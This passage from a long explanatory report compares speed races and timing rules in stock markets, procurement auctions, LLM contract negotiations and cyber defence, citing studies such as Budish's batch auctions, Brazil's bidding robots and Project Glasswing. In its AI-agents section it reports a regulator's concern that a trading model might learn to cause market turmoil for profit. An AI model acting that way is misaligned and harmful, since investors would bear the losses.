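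The official figures suggest that this happened. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade publication's summary of the report, states that fast traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in a few seconds but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The program's rule required it to sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to that volume, although the fast traders had absorbed almost nothing.

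#### How the pause worked

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, had a safeguard called Stop Logic for cascades of *stop orders*, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a given level. In a cascade, each sale pushes the price down far enough to trigger the next. If a cascade would have moved the price by more than six index points, Stop Logic put the market into a "reserve state" for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during that time, but no trades took place. The exchange then set a new price by auction, as it does every morning, and resumed continuous trading.

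CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to supply the missing offers. The timing supports that account. The fund company's program also kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising, so its orders alone cannot explain why the price fell.

But the pause applied only to the futures contract, and a circuit breaker on one exchange does not protect the markets linked to it. In the minutes that followed, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

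#### Where accounts of the cause differ

*The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) supports the official explanation that a nervous market and one very large, badly executed order caused the crash. Other researchers and officials emphasize different causes.

Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identified every account trading the E-mini. They found that high-frequency traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the three previous days, while slower market makers changed their behaviour. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. These findings agree with Hammond and colleagues' view that fast programs contributed to the crash without causing it, and they mean that a program can add to a crash without malfunctioning.

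Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel before they were filled. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders in the E-mini before he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, and he admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance. Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, because his orders were far from the current price and such orders had almost no effect on later prices. They concede that nobody can rule out that other traders' programs were reacting to them.

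**Broken links between markets.** Normally, traders keep prices similar across markets by buying in one and selling in another. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* presents suggestive evidence that this trading broke down. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, they write that prices drifted apart across exchanges just before the crash, and that the stocks whose prices drifted apart first were also the first to crash.

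**Late data.** Aldrich and colleagues found that one public feed reported trades in the S&P 500 fund with a growing delay, which began at about the same time as the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to mark the reports as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not tell how old the prices were, and returned when they could. If so, the delay was part of the cause of the crash, and the pause would have contributed less to the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary, and the feed began marking reports as late shortly after the pause, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

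### Replacing the queue with batches

Stop Logic ended its pause with an auction. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges hold auctions all day, for example every tenth of a second. In these *frequent batch auctions*, the exchange collects orders during each interval and then executes all the trades at the single price at which supply meets demand.

Suppose the market maker with the outdated offer at £10.01 is now 10 microseconds slower than its rivals. In a continuous market it would lose every race. With an auction every tenth of a second, it can nearly always cancel before the auction. It is too late only if the news arrives in a particular 10-microsecond window near the end of the interval, which happens in one jump in 10,000. Even then, the nine snipers have to outbid each other for the same 1,000 shares, so the price rises to about £10.05 and the market maker loses almost nothing.

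*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of how trading rules have changed, sets out the case against batching. No trade can occur between auctions, so prices take longer to respond to news. Aldridge cites theoretical work by Du and Zhu, who found that when news arrives at random, the best trading frequency is much higher than the frequency of news. In Aldridge's own simulations, traders gain 52 per cent more in total from a continuous public market than from batches, partly because even the most urgent trader waits half an interval on average. With an interval of a tenth of a second, though, that wait is only a twentieth of a second, so the objection is much stronger against long intervals than against the short ones Budish and colleagues propose.

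Several European venues run periodic auctions alongside continuous markets. Auctions like these can protect the people who use them, but they depend on a continuous market to supply the price. According to Aldridge, a 2019 review by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, found that traders had tied 99.9 per cent of the auction orders to prices set elsewhere. These auctions have kept growing. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) reports that ESMA documented a fall in public continuous trading between 2022 and 2025, with more activity in closing auctions, frequent batch auctions and direct trading with dealers.

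Short batches may also do little to prevent crashes. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) estimates that auctions would have to be between five minutes and an hour apart to substantially soften the effect of a large order. The fund company's large order in 2010 took 13 minutes to sell its first 35,000 contracts, so an auction every tenth of a second would have split that selling into thousands of small steps. Budish and colleagues expect batches to make markets somewhat more stable, because programs would have time to process one set of prices before the next and exchanges' computers would be less likely to fall behind. They argue this informally, separately from their model.

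In a model by Budish, Lee and Shim, the first exchange to adopt batching would gain customers by saving investors money. But other exchanges could copy it, and competition would then wipe out its profit from switching. Batching would also destroy an existing source of income, since US exchanges earn more than $1 billion a year by selling fast connections and data. The exchanges may therefore all keep continuous trading, much as players sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, while investors bear the cost. Budish thinks a modest push from regulators might be enough to change this.

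### Speed bumps

An exchange can also keep trading continuous but delay some messages. IEX, a US exchange, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds, at least 35 times the usual margin of victory in speed races in London.

Delaying everyone's messages equally does not change who comes first. In the example, all ten messages would arrive 350 microseconds later and the market maker would still lose nine times in ten. Such a delay helps mainly when the exchange itself adjusts the price of a standing order to match prices elsewhere, because it can update the price while the snipers' orders are still waiting.

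Other designs delay only the orders that would take up an existing offer and let cancellations through at once. In the example, the market maker then wins every race, so it has no sniping losses to recover from investors. But its offers become less reliable, because being able to move last also lets it back out of trades with investors who aren't sniping. An investor who sends an honest order to buy at £10.01 may find that the market maker has withdrawn the offer during the delay.

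Regulators have had to rule on proposed speed bumps one at a time. Aquilina and colleagues list proposals from the Chicago Stock Exchange in 2016 and from ICE Futures, the London Metal Exchange and Cboe EDGA in 2019, and see no broad consensus on which rules are appropriate. Their London estimate suggests that a speed bump could cut the cost of trading by at most about 17 per cent, if it ended sniping entirely.

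### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The best evidence on batching comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which matched orders in an auction about every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. The exchange said the change would make trading more efficient and give traders more information before they traded (Taipei Times, 2020).

Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared Taiwan's 100 largest stocks with stocks in South Korea, where trading rules had not changed. Their results largely match the theory of sniping. After Taiwan switched to continuous trading, prices moved further against market makers just after they had traded, as happens when others pick off outdated offers. The other components of trading costs fell, but by less, so trading became more expensive overall. Volume rose, probably because sniping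 generates trades. Some measures of price accuracy improved and others got worse.

The cost increase was concentrated in the most heavily traded stocks. In the least traded third of the sample, the two effects cancelled out. Lee and colleagues also studied smaller companies. Their 2026 study, which Aldridge summarises, found that continuous trading made these companies' shares easier to trade and their prices more accurate. Faster traders got more of these gains, and individual investors in the smaller stocks lost more.

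Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) is more favourable to continuous trading. It compares Taiwan with Hong Kong and finds higher volume and lower spreads under continuous trading. Citadel Securities is a market maker, so it has a stake in the question. If some of the extra trades are snipes, higher volume is also weak evidence that investors are better off.

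The switch came in the first weeks of the pandemic, when markets everywhere were in turmoil, so all three comparisons may mix its effects with those of the pandemic. Indriawan and colleagues chose South Korea partly because it responded to the pandemic similarly, and their results hold when they leave out the most turbulent weeks.

Taiwan's auctions were also five seconds apart, which is 50 times the interval Budish and colleagues propose and far longer than needed to stop a race that lasts microseconds. Taiwan had shortened the interval from 25 seconds to five between 2010 and 2014, and Aldridge cites a study by Twu and Wang that found better market quality overall at the shorter interval. Smaller stocks might therefore have made much of their 2020 gains with more frequent auctions, without any return to racing. No exchange has yet tested this by moving from five seconds to a tenth of a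 second.

### Who sets the order on a blockchain

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain together. It adds transactions in batches called blocks, but the transactions in a block usually take effect one after another, each at its own price, so somebody has to choose their order. On many blockchains this is a *block builder*, who can see the waiting transactions and place others ahead of them. If a large purchase is about to raise a price, the builder can buy first and sell afterwards. The profit available from controlling the order is called *maximal extractable value*. Aldridge describes it as an institutionalised form of the front-running that batch auctions were meant to remove. Batching protects traders only if everyone in a batch gets the same price, or if nobody can choose the order within it.

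Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions on behalf of the Ethereum blockchain, used to avoid this problem by handling transactions in order of arrival. That produced the same kind of speed race as on a stock exchange. In April 2025 it began auctioning priority instead. The highest bidder gets an express lane for one minute, while the network delays everyone else's transactions by 200 milliseconds.

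In the share example, the holder of the express lane wins every race, so the lane is worth £40 for each jump in the share price. If several firms bid for the lane, they will push its price towards that amount. Money that the firms would have spent on faster connections then goes to the network, so less of it is wasted. Auctioning priority can end the conflict among the racers, but market makers still lose £40 per jump, and investors still pay the same 2p spread to cover that loss. The auction also gives one firm a head start 20,000 times longer than the 10 microseconds that typically decide a race in London.

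### AI agents as traders

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that more advanced AI could make trading less stable in two ways. Firms with similar models might take similar positions and then all sell at once under stress. A model might also learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. Something like the first danger arose in 2010, when many programs withdrew or sold in the same few minutes. The second would be new, since the fund company's program in 2010 was designed only to complete its sale.

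Language models are much too slow to take part in the races. The quickest in the experiments described earlier needed at least a twentieth of a second to respond, thousands of times longer than the gap that decides a typical race. Language models are more likely to choose positions, or to write and adjust the fast programs that do the racing. A slow agent that leaves offers in a continuous market is an easy target for snipers. In a batch auction, it might miss several rounds before it reacted to news, but as long as at least two faster traders wanted its shares, they would bid the price up to roughly the right level.

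If a crash involved AI agents, investigators would struggle to prove it. Those who studied the 2010 crash had full trading records, down to individual accounts, and still disagreed six years later about whether Sarao had helped cause it. Aldrich and colleagues think this was partly because nobody outside the firms could inspect the programs running that day. The one program whose rule became public was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. A trading agent built on a large neural network has no such simple rule to disclose, so even its owner may be unable to say why it sold.

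## Procurement auctions and automated purchasing

Governments and companies buy many of their goods through *reverse auctions*, in which suppliers compete by lowering their prices. A supplier that bids one second too late may lose a year's business, whereas a trading firm that loses a race on a stock exchange can enter another about a minute later. How the auction closes largely determines whether a slow supplier can still respond to a faster one's bid.

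### Four ways to close an auction

Suppose two suppliers, A and B, are bidding to sell laptops to a school district. The job would cost A $80,000 and B $90,000, and neither knows the other's costs. A's staff type in their bids and take 19 seconds to answer a new one, while B's software takes one second. Each new bid is $10 below the last. A now has the lowest bid, at $100,000.

| Closing rule | What happens | Winner | Price |
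|---|---|---|---|
| Hard close: the auction ends at a fixed time | B bids in the last second and A cannot answer | B | $99,990 |
| Extension: the auction continues until nobody has bid for ten minutes | Each answers the other until B reaches its costs | A | About $90,000 |
| Random close: the auction ends at a secret moment in the next 30 minutes | B leads for 19 of every 20 seconds | B, 95% of the time | $98,200–$100,000 |
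| Sealed bid: each supplier names one price, unseen by the other | Neither can answer | A | $90,000 |

The sealed-bid result assumes that each supplier thinks the other's costs are equally likely to be anywhere between $70,000 and $100,000. In equilibrium, each then bids halfway between its own costs and $100,000, so A bids $90,000 and B bids $95,000.

The hard close costs the district about $10,000 more than the extension does. B earns no more than A would have earned, so the extra money only covers B's higher costs and is wasted. A loses the contract, although it could have done the job for less.

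With a random close, bidders don't know which second will be the last, but fast replies are an advantage throughout the closing period. *Auction Length and Prices* (Borges de Oliveira, Fabregas and Fazekas, 2019) explains that a bidder's chance of winning against one rival is the rival's response time divided by the sum of both response times. B's chance is 19/20. A could overcome this disadvantage by cutting its price straight to $89,990, which B can't beat without losing money. But A doesn't know how low B will go, and any cut larger than necessary reduces A's own profit.

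### Late bidding on eBay and Amazon

Roth and Ockenfels (2002), in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, compared 240 auctions on eBay with 240 on Amazon. eBay ended each auction at a fixed time, while Amazon extended each auction until ten minutes had passed without a bid. In the last five minutes, 40 per cent of eBay's computer auctions and 59 per cent of its antiques auctions received a bid, compared with about 3 per cent on Amazon. In the last minute, 89 of the eBay auctions received a bid, compared with one of the Amazon auctions.

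Both sites offered *proxy bidding*, which let a bidder enter a maximum on the first day and have the site raise the bid only as far as necessary. Waiting could still help, because many people instead raised their bids a little each time someone outbid them, and a last-second bid left them no time to do so. Antiques experts had another reason to wait, since others could infer from their early bids that a piece was valuable. More experienced bidders bid later on eBay but earlier on Amazon, which suggests that they were responding to the rules and not just procrastinating.

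Waiting to bid was risky. In a survey, 86 per cent of the late bidders who responded said that at least one of their bids had arrived after the auction closed.

Buyers and sellers chose which site to use, so the users of the two sites may have differed in other ways. Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, removed this problem by randomly assigning 180 people to different ending rules. Pairs bid for an artificial item worth between $6 and $10 to each of them. They first had time to respond to each other's bids, then could each make one late bid. By the 18th auction, about 10 per cent of bidders bid late when a late bid extended the auction. Under a hard close, 50 per cent bid late when one late bid in five got lost, and 80 per cent did so when every bid arrived.

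The extension rule was also slightly more likely than the other rules to give the item to the bidder who valued it more, and it raised slightly more money. Sealed bids did worst on both measures. Bidders in those auctions started out bidding too low and found out only after they had lost.

Lost bids affected who won more than the price. Among experienced bidders under a hard close, the bidder who valued the item more won 98 per cent of auctions when all bids arrived and 88 per cent when some were lost, while median revenue fell only from $6.73 to $6.62. Ariely and colleagues warn against applying their revenue and efficiency results directly to real auctions, which usually have more bidders and fewer lost bids.

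### Brazil's bidding robots

Until October 2019, auctions on Brazil's federal purchasing site, Comprasnet, ended at a random time within a closing period of up to 30 minutes. Suppliers could see the best offer in real time, but the site had no proxy bidding, so some bought or built programs that automatically responded to rivals' bids.

*Uso de robôs nos pregões eletrônicos* (Jezini Netto, 2015) reproduces the bids from one auction that the federal audit court examined. Company A lowered its price 16 times, and company C bid once. Company B's robot undercut each of these bids, usually within about a second. B held the lowest bid 96 per cent of the time and won with a bid of about 1,633,990 reais.

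The price fell by about 66,000 reais, but B's 17 bids undercut its rivals by only about 90 reais in total. Company A made nearly all of the reduction, and the robot took advantage of it. The slow bidder was clearly harmed. Whether the buyer was also harmed depends on how much lower A would have gone, which is not in the record.

The audit court ordered the planning ministry in 2010 to put suppliers on an equal footing. Heckert (2015), in *Uso de robôs em pregões eletrônicos*, lists what the ministry tried, and Menegatti and Lucinda (2024), in *Restrições a robôs em pregões eletrônicos*, give the dates on which the two main rules took effect:

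| Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A supplier that bids again within 6 seconds must pass a test designed to block programs | Adopted |
| 2011 | One sealed bid per supplier after the random close | Rejected by the ministry's lawyers, who found no legal basis |
| 17 January 2012 | At least 20 seconds between bids by the same supplier | Adopted |
| 2012 | Rounds in which each supplier bids once | Rejected by the lawyers, who thought it would harm competition |
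| 2 January 2014 | At least 3 seconds before anyone can beat the best bid | Adopted |

The rejected rounds were a form of batching, since a fast reply would have earned nothing within a round.

The 20-second rule slows the robot and its rival equally. Suppose company A bids every 20 seconds, as often as the rule allows, and the robot answers in 0.8 seconds. The robot still leads for 19.2 of every 20 seconds, or 96 per cent of the time. The 3-second rule reduces this only to 17 seconds, or 85 per cent.

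To measure the effect on prices, Menegatti and Lucinda studied nearly 4,900 coffee auctions held between 2011 and 2015. They compared Comprasnet with a similar site run by the state of São Paulo, which did not adopt the two rules. The 20-second rule had no clear effect on prices. With both rules in force, federal agencies paid about 15 per cent more than they had before either rule was introduced, although each auction attracted about 3.6 more bidders. Menegatti and Lucinda attribute the increase to slower replies, which caused more auctions to end while a bidder was still willing to go lower.

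If this is right, the rules helped slow suppliers at the buyer's expense. But the estimate depends heavily on the method. In the simplest comparison, prices fell by about 7 per cent, and the price increase appears only when the researchers account for which agency was buying. When they also allow prices on the two sites to follow different trends, the estimated increase drops to about 4 per cent, with a margin of error that includes both zero and 15 per cent. The increase in bidders disappears in that test. The study compares periods with different rules, not auctions with and without robots.

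Stronger evidence shows that ending an auction too soon costs the buyer money. Comprasnet set the length of the closing period at random, so Borges de Oliveira and colleagues could treat the differences in length like an experiment. In about 560,000 purchases from 2015 to 2017, a closing period ten minutes longer lowered prices by about 6 per cent. Almost half of the auctions with a closing period of 100 seconds or less received no bids during it, which suggests that suppliers had been holding back and ran out of time. Szerman also found in *Public procurement auctions* that the random close did not prevent late bidding.

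The size of suppliers' price cuts mattered more than how often they bid, so Borges de Oliveira and colleagues doubt that rapid bidding by robots helped produce the lowest prices. This part of their evidence is weaker because they could not randomise how suppliers bid. The finding is also compatible with the coffee study. Two robots may quickly bid each other down to their costs, while one robot facing a slow human has no reason to cut its price by more than a few reais.

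By 2019 the state of São Paulo was extending auctions whenever a bid arrived in the last three minutes, and usually required each supplier to cut its own previous price by at least 0.5 per cent. No one seems to have measured how this affected prices. The nearest estimate comes from Borges de Oliveira and colleagues, who calculated from past auctions that Comprasnet would have paid 1.1 per cent less if a large late cut had extended the closing period to the full 30 minutes. But suppliers might bid differently if they knew about the extension.

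Members of Brazil's congress considered a bill to ban bidding software and bar offenders from public contracts for two years, but Jezini Netto asks how anyone could prove that a bidder was not human. One alternative Heckert lists is to give every supplier the same bidding software. This would resemble eBay's proxy bidding, and suppliers' reaction times would no longer matter.

### Language models that negotiate supply contracts

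Brazil's robots could only lower a price, but language models can also negotiate quantities and payments, usually by taking turns with one counterpart. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was likely to be, and either side could accept an offer or propose another contract.

The models reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time. Before accounting for delay, their contracts achieved 95.4 per cent of the value of the best possible contracts. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational players. Under the game's rules, a deal was worth less with each round, and the models lost between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible value to delay, depending on how patient the two sides were.

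These losses reflect waiting costs that the researchers chose as a stress test, not costs measured at firms. If agents exchange offers within seconds, an extra round may cost almost nothing unless stocks or prices change in the meantime. Longer bargaining did not always lead to worse results. The most capable models took 3.25 rounds and achieved 98.9 per cent of the possible value, while the weakest took 2.75 rounds and achieved only 91 per cent.

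A high rate of agreement can also hide bad deals. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the most capable never did. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a separate test of 13 agents, found that leading models closed nearly all the deals they could but differed in how much value they obtained.

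Who proposed first seems to have mattered little in Liang and Xu's negotiations. The patience that the prompts assigned to each side accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the value. The order of proposals, the models' capability and the type of buyer together accounted for the other 10 per cent. Buyers in the simulated marketplace described earlier strongly favoured the first proposal, but they were choosing among several sellers. In a negotiation between two parties, a first offer cannot shut out a competitor, and the other side can reject it.

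An owner can tell its agent to act patiently even if delay is expensive for the firm. In the experiment, each agent knew how patient the other was supposed to be, but a real counterpart would have to decide whether to believe that the agent was patient. If both owners tell their agents to hold out, they may lose time without either gaining an advantage.

Slow replies can also prevent deals. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026), software agents for shippers and carriers negotiated freight prices in a simulated market. One large language model secured a carrier only 2.5 per cent of the time because, running on a single-processor workstation, it took longer than the 90-second limit to answer. Faster hardware might have fixed this. Some of its lost deals may have gone to other shippers, in which case the slow agent's owner lost more than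 the market did.

### How far companies have gone

Several large companies were using automated negotiation by 2026. Liang and Xu report that Walmart used agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Boeing, BP and other large buyers used similar services. Their sources are the vendors' own websites, which do not establish how many contracts the agents completed without human approval. Commercial systems usually include cost checks and human sign-off, which the experiments left out. There appears to be no independent figure for the share of corporate purchasing that autonomous agents handled.

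No public dataset seems to cover real supply contracts in which both sides used language models, so nobody can yet say how often a slower agent loses a contract or a buyer pays more because an agent answered late. Researchers would need logs with the time of every offer, including those in failed negotiations, but purchasing records normally list only signed contracts.

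## Cyber defence and military alerts

Unlike a supplier in an auction, who reveals a move by making it, an attacker who finds a way into a rival's network can keep it secret for years. The network's owner may learn of a break-in only long afterwards. Both sides have to decide when to act without knowing whether the other has already moved.

### Use it now or wait

A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A state that can exploit one loses this capability once the maker repairs the flaw, and using it makes discovery more likely. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) describe such a capability by two probabilities:

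- **Stealth (*S*)** is the chance that it will still work next year if its holder uses it now.
- **Persistence (*P*)** is the chance that it will still work next year if its holder does not use it now.

The holder also considers the *stakes*, which are what it would gain from a successful use now. It knows this year's stakes, but for later years it knows only how likely different stakes are.

Let *V* be the value of having the capability and *w* the value today of a gain one year away. Using the capability when the stakes are *s* is worth *s* + *wSV*, and waiting is worth *wPV*. The holder should therefore use it when

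*s* ≥ *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*.

In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, *w* is 0.9, and stealth is half of persistence. If persistence is 0.8, the capability is worth 5.77 under the best policy. The threshold for acting is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so the holder waits when the stakes are 1 or 2 and acts when they are 3 or more. If persistence is 0.2, the capability is worth 3.85 and the threshold falls to about 0.35, so the holder acts at once, whatever the stakes.

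Greater stealth also encourages early use, because the holder can expect to use the capability again. Rare but very high stakes encourage patience. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and persistence is 0.8, the holder waits for stakes of 8 or more and does nothing in half of all years. A network owner who sees no attacks in quiet years therefore learns little about what a rival could do in a crisis.

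In the model, the more people search for flaws, the sooner someone finds and repairs any given one, so persistence falls and holders have reason to attack earlier. In the example, a fall in persistence from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the chance of use in the first year from two in three to certainty, although it also cuts the capability's value by a third. A large repair campaign could therefore bring some attacks forward even while it reduces the total harm. Fearon's declining state similarly attacks before its rival grows stronger.

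Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to real cases, with mixed success. Stuxnet, the program that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, fits well. It depended on several unknown flaws at once, so it probably had low persistence, but it was stealthy enough to escape detection for 17 months. The model predicts early use in such a case. Axelrod and Iliev also suggest that China spies on foreign companies in ordinary years, instead of saving its capabilities, because those capabilities have either low persistence or high stealth. But outsiders can rarely measure either, so the model can explain almost any decision after the fact.

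Axelrod and Iliev's model also has only one decision-maker. They leave it to later work to model the case where each side can attack the other. If an attack could destroy the victim's own capabilities, the persistence of each side's capabilities would depend on the other's restraint, and both sides would have another reason to attack first.

### When neither side knows who is in control

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models a contest between an attacker and a defender for control of a resource, such as a server. Either can take control at any time by making a move, which for the defender might mean changing a password or reinstalling a machine. Neither sees the other's moves, and each finds out who was in control only when it moves. A player's score is the share of time it controls the resource, minus a penalty for its moves.

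Suppose the attacker and defender each move at regular intervals, starting at a random time. Each move costs the defender the value of one day of control over the server, and costs the attacker the value of two days. An attacker who breaks in at a random moment between two clean-ups keeps the server for half the gap on average. If the defender cleans the server every four days, a break-in gives the attacker an average of two days of control, which exactly equals its cost.

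In equilibrium, the defender cleans the server every four days and the attacker breaks in every eight. The defender controls the server three quarters of the time and spends a quarter of its value on cleaning, so it keeps half the value. The attacker breaks even, and together the two sides waste half of the server's value.

The defender can do better by cleaning slightly more often than every four days. The attacker then loses money on each break-in, so its best choice is to give up if it knows the defender's rate. This leaves the defender with about three quarters of the server's value. But once the attacker has gone, the defender could save money by cleaning less often, and an attacker that expected this would return. The faster schedule therefore works only if the defender commits to it and the attacker knows this, which makes the defender a leader in the sense used earlier.

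The defender should reveal how often it cleans the server, but not when. An attacker that learns the time of the last clean-up can break in immediately afterwards and hold the server for nearly four days at a cost equivalent to two. Van Dijk and colleagues show that the defender can remove this advantage by leaving suitably random gaps between clean-ups.

The defender also benefits from losing less with each move. If that loss falls to half a day, the attacker breaks in only every 16 days in equilibrium, although the defender cleans no more often than before. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend systems that owners can reset quickly and cheaply.

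All this assumes that a clean-up works. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that some intruders hide in network equipment in ways that routinely survive reboots and standard repairs (Kutscher, 2026). One such tool stayed in place for nearly 400 days. A defender facing an intruder like that could clean every four days and never regain control.

### How long defenders have

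A software maker makes a visible move when it announces a flaw and publishes a *patch*, or repair. Users can then install the patch, and attackers can study it to learn where unpatched systems are weak.

Attackers often respond to disclosed flaws before defenders do. Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, reports that attackers used 91 per cent of exploited flaws with published working test code within 48 hours, and that the fastest took 35 minutes. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 per cent of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

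Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that, on Google's figures, the average time from a patch to the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. The negative figures mean that some attacks began before a patch existed, though a few flaws that attackers exploited long in advance could pull the average below zero.

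*The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* (Heaton, 2026) used a different measure and found much slower exploitation. It examined 1,732 flaws that the US government lists as exploited, and the median time from publication to confirmed exploitation was 242 days. About 13 per cent of the flaws were confirmed as exploited on or before the day they were published, and 45 per cent more than a year afterwards. These figures probably overstate the time defenders had, because confirmation can come well after the first attack. CrowdStrike's figure understates that time for flaws in general, because it covers only those with public test code.

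Repair is slow by most of these standards. Verizon's 2026 report found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a known exploited flaw, up from 32 the year before. They had fully patched only 26 per cent of such flaws, down from 38 per cent (Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026)). The data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so the surge cannot explain the decline. The credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days (Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026)).

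The benefit of faster patching depends on which measure is more accurate. By Heaton's figures, an organisation that installed every patch within 30 days would have patched about two thirds of the flaws before confirmed exploitation. Even a week would usually have been too slow by Rapid7's figures.

### Giving defenders the first move

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to change the order by giving selected defenders access to its model Claude Mythos Preview before the public, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers with such a model could presumably have found them too, so Anthropic gave defenders a head start. According to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026), about 50 partners took part at first and had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities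 by early June.

A head start of this kind helps only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers get a comparable tool. Once a flaw is found, someone has to check it, write a patch and persuade users to install it. Anthropic explains that, by convention, finders keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. If a partner had found a flaw on the launch date, 7 April, and the maker had needed the full 90 days to release a patch, half of the affected organisations would still have been exposed on 18 August at Verizon's median speed, or until the start of October at Moody's. Both medians come from flaws that attackers were known to be using, so organisations may well be slower to patch others.

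The search went much faster than the repairs. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the totals for early November:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
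| Made public | 7,349 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Checking reports also takes maintainers' time. The team behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

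The ledger probably undercounts repairs. In September, VulnCheck could not reconcile Anthropic's claim of 421 fixes with the ledger, which then showed about half that number. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures. It also points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Outsiders cannot count those repairs, which may be the programme's main achievement.

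In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic would not release details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers may already have had comparable tools, which would mean the defenders' head start was shorter than it looked.

VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Defenders may have closed the holes in time, or attackers may have had little interest in them. The count doesn't settle which explanation is right, because nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened without the programme.

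The available evidence therefore suggests that Glasswing sped up the discovery of software flaws much more than their repair, at least in open-source software. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme and set three levels of access. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still regarded repair as the bottleneck. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) describe a more general imbalance, in which one person can deploy automated attacks with little equipment, while automated defence needs testing, integration and coordination across an organisation. Defenders may spend much of a head start on that work.

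### Containment at home and action against others

Once an intruder is inside a network, how quickly the defender reacts matters more than its patching schedule. Often one criminal group breaks in and another does the damage. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-over to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second's tools in advance. That is too short for a security team to discuss a response. But Mandiant does not attribute the breaches of 2025 to AI, and the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, so slow detection remains at least as serious a problem as slow response.

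Attacks on electricity grids leave even less time to respond. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) give the example of a grid that may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent a wider failure, while its official procedures take minutes or longer. They call this mismatch the "governance latency gap". They propose that people decide in advance what the system may do, set thresholds at which a person must step in, and keep records for later review. Most systems in use already work within tight limits, and Yazdinejad and colleagues describe fully autonomous defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage.

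How dangerous an automatic response is depends on whose systems it affects:

| Automatic response | Who pays for a mistake |
|---|---|
| Isolating a machine on one's own network | The owner, who can usually reconnect it |
| Blocking or rerouting outside traffic | The owner and connected networks, possibly abroad |
| Disrupting a suspected attacker's systems | Whoever owns them, who may be innocent and may retaliate |

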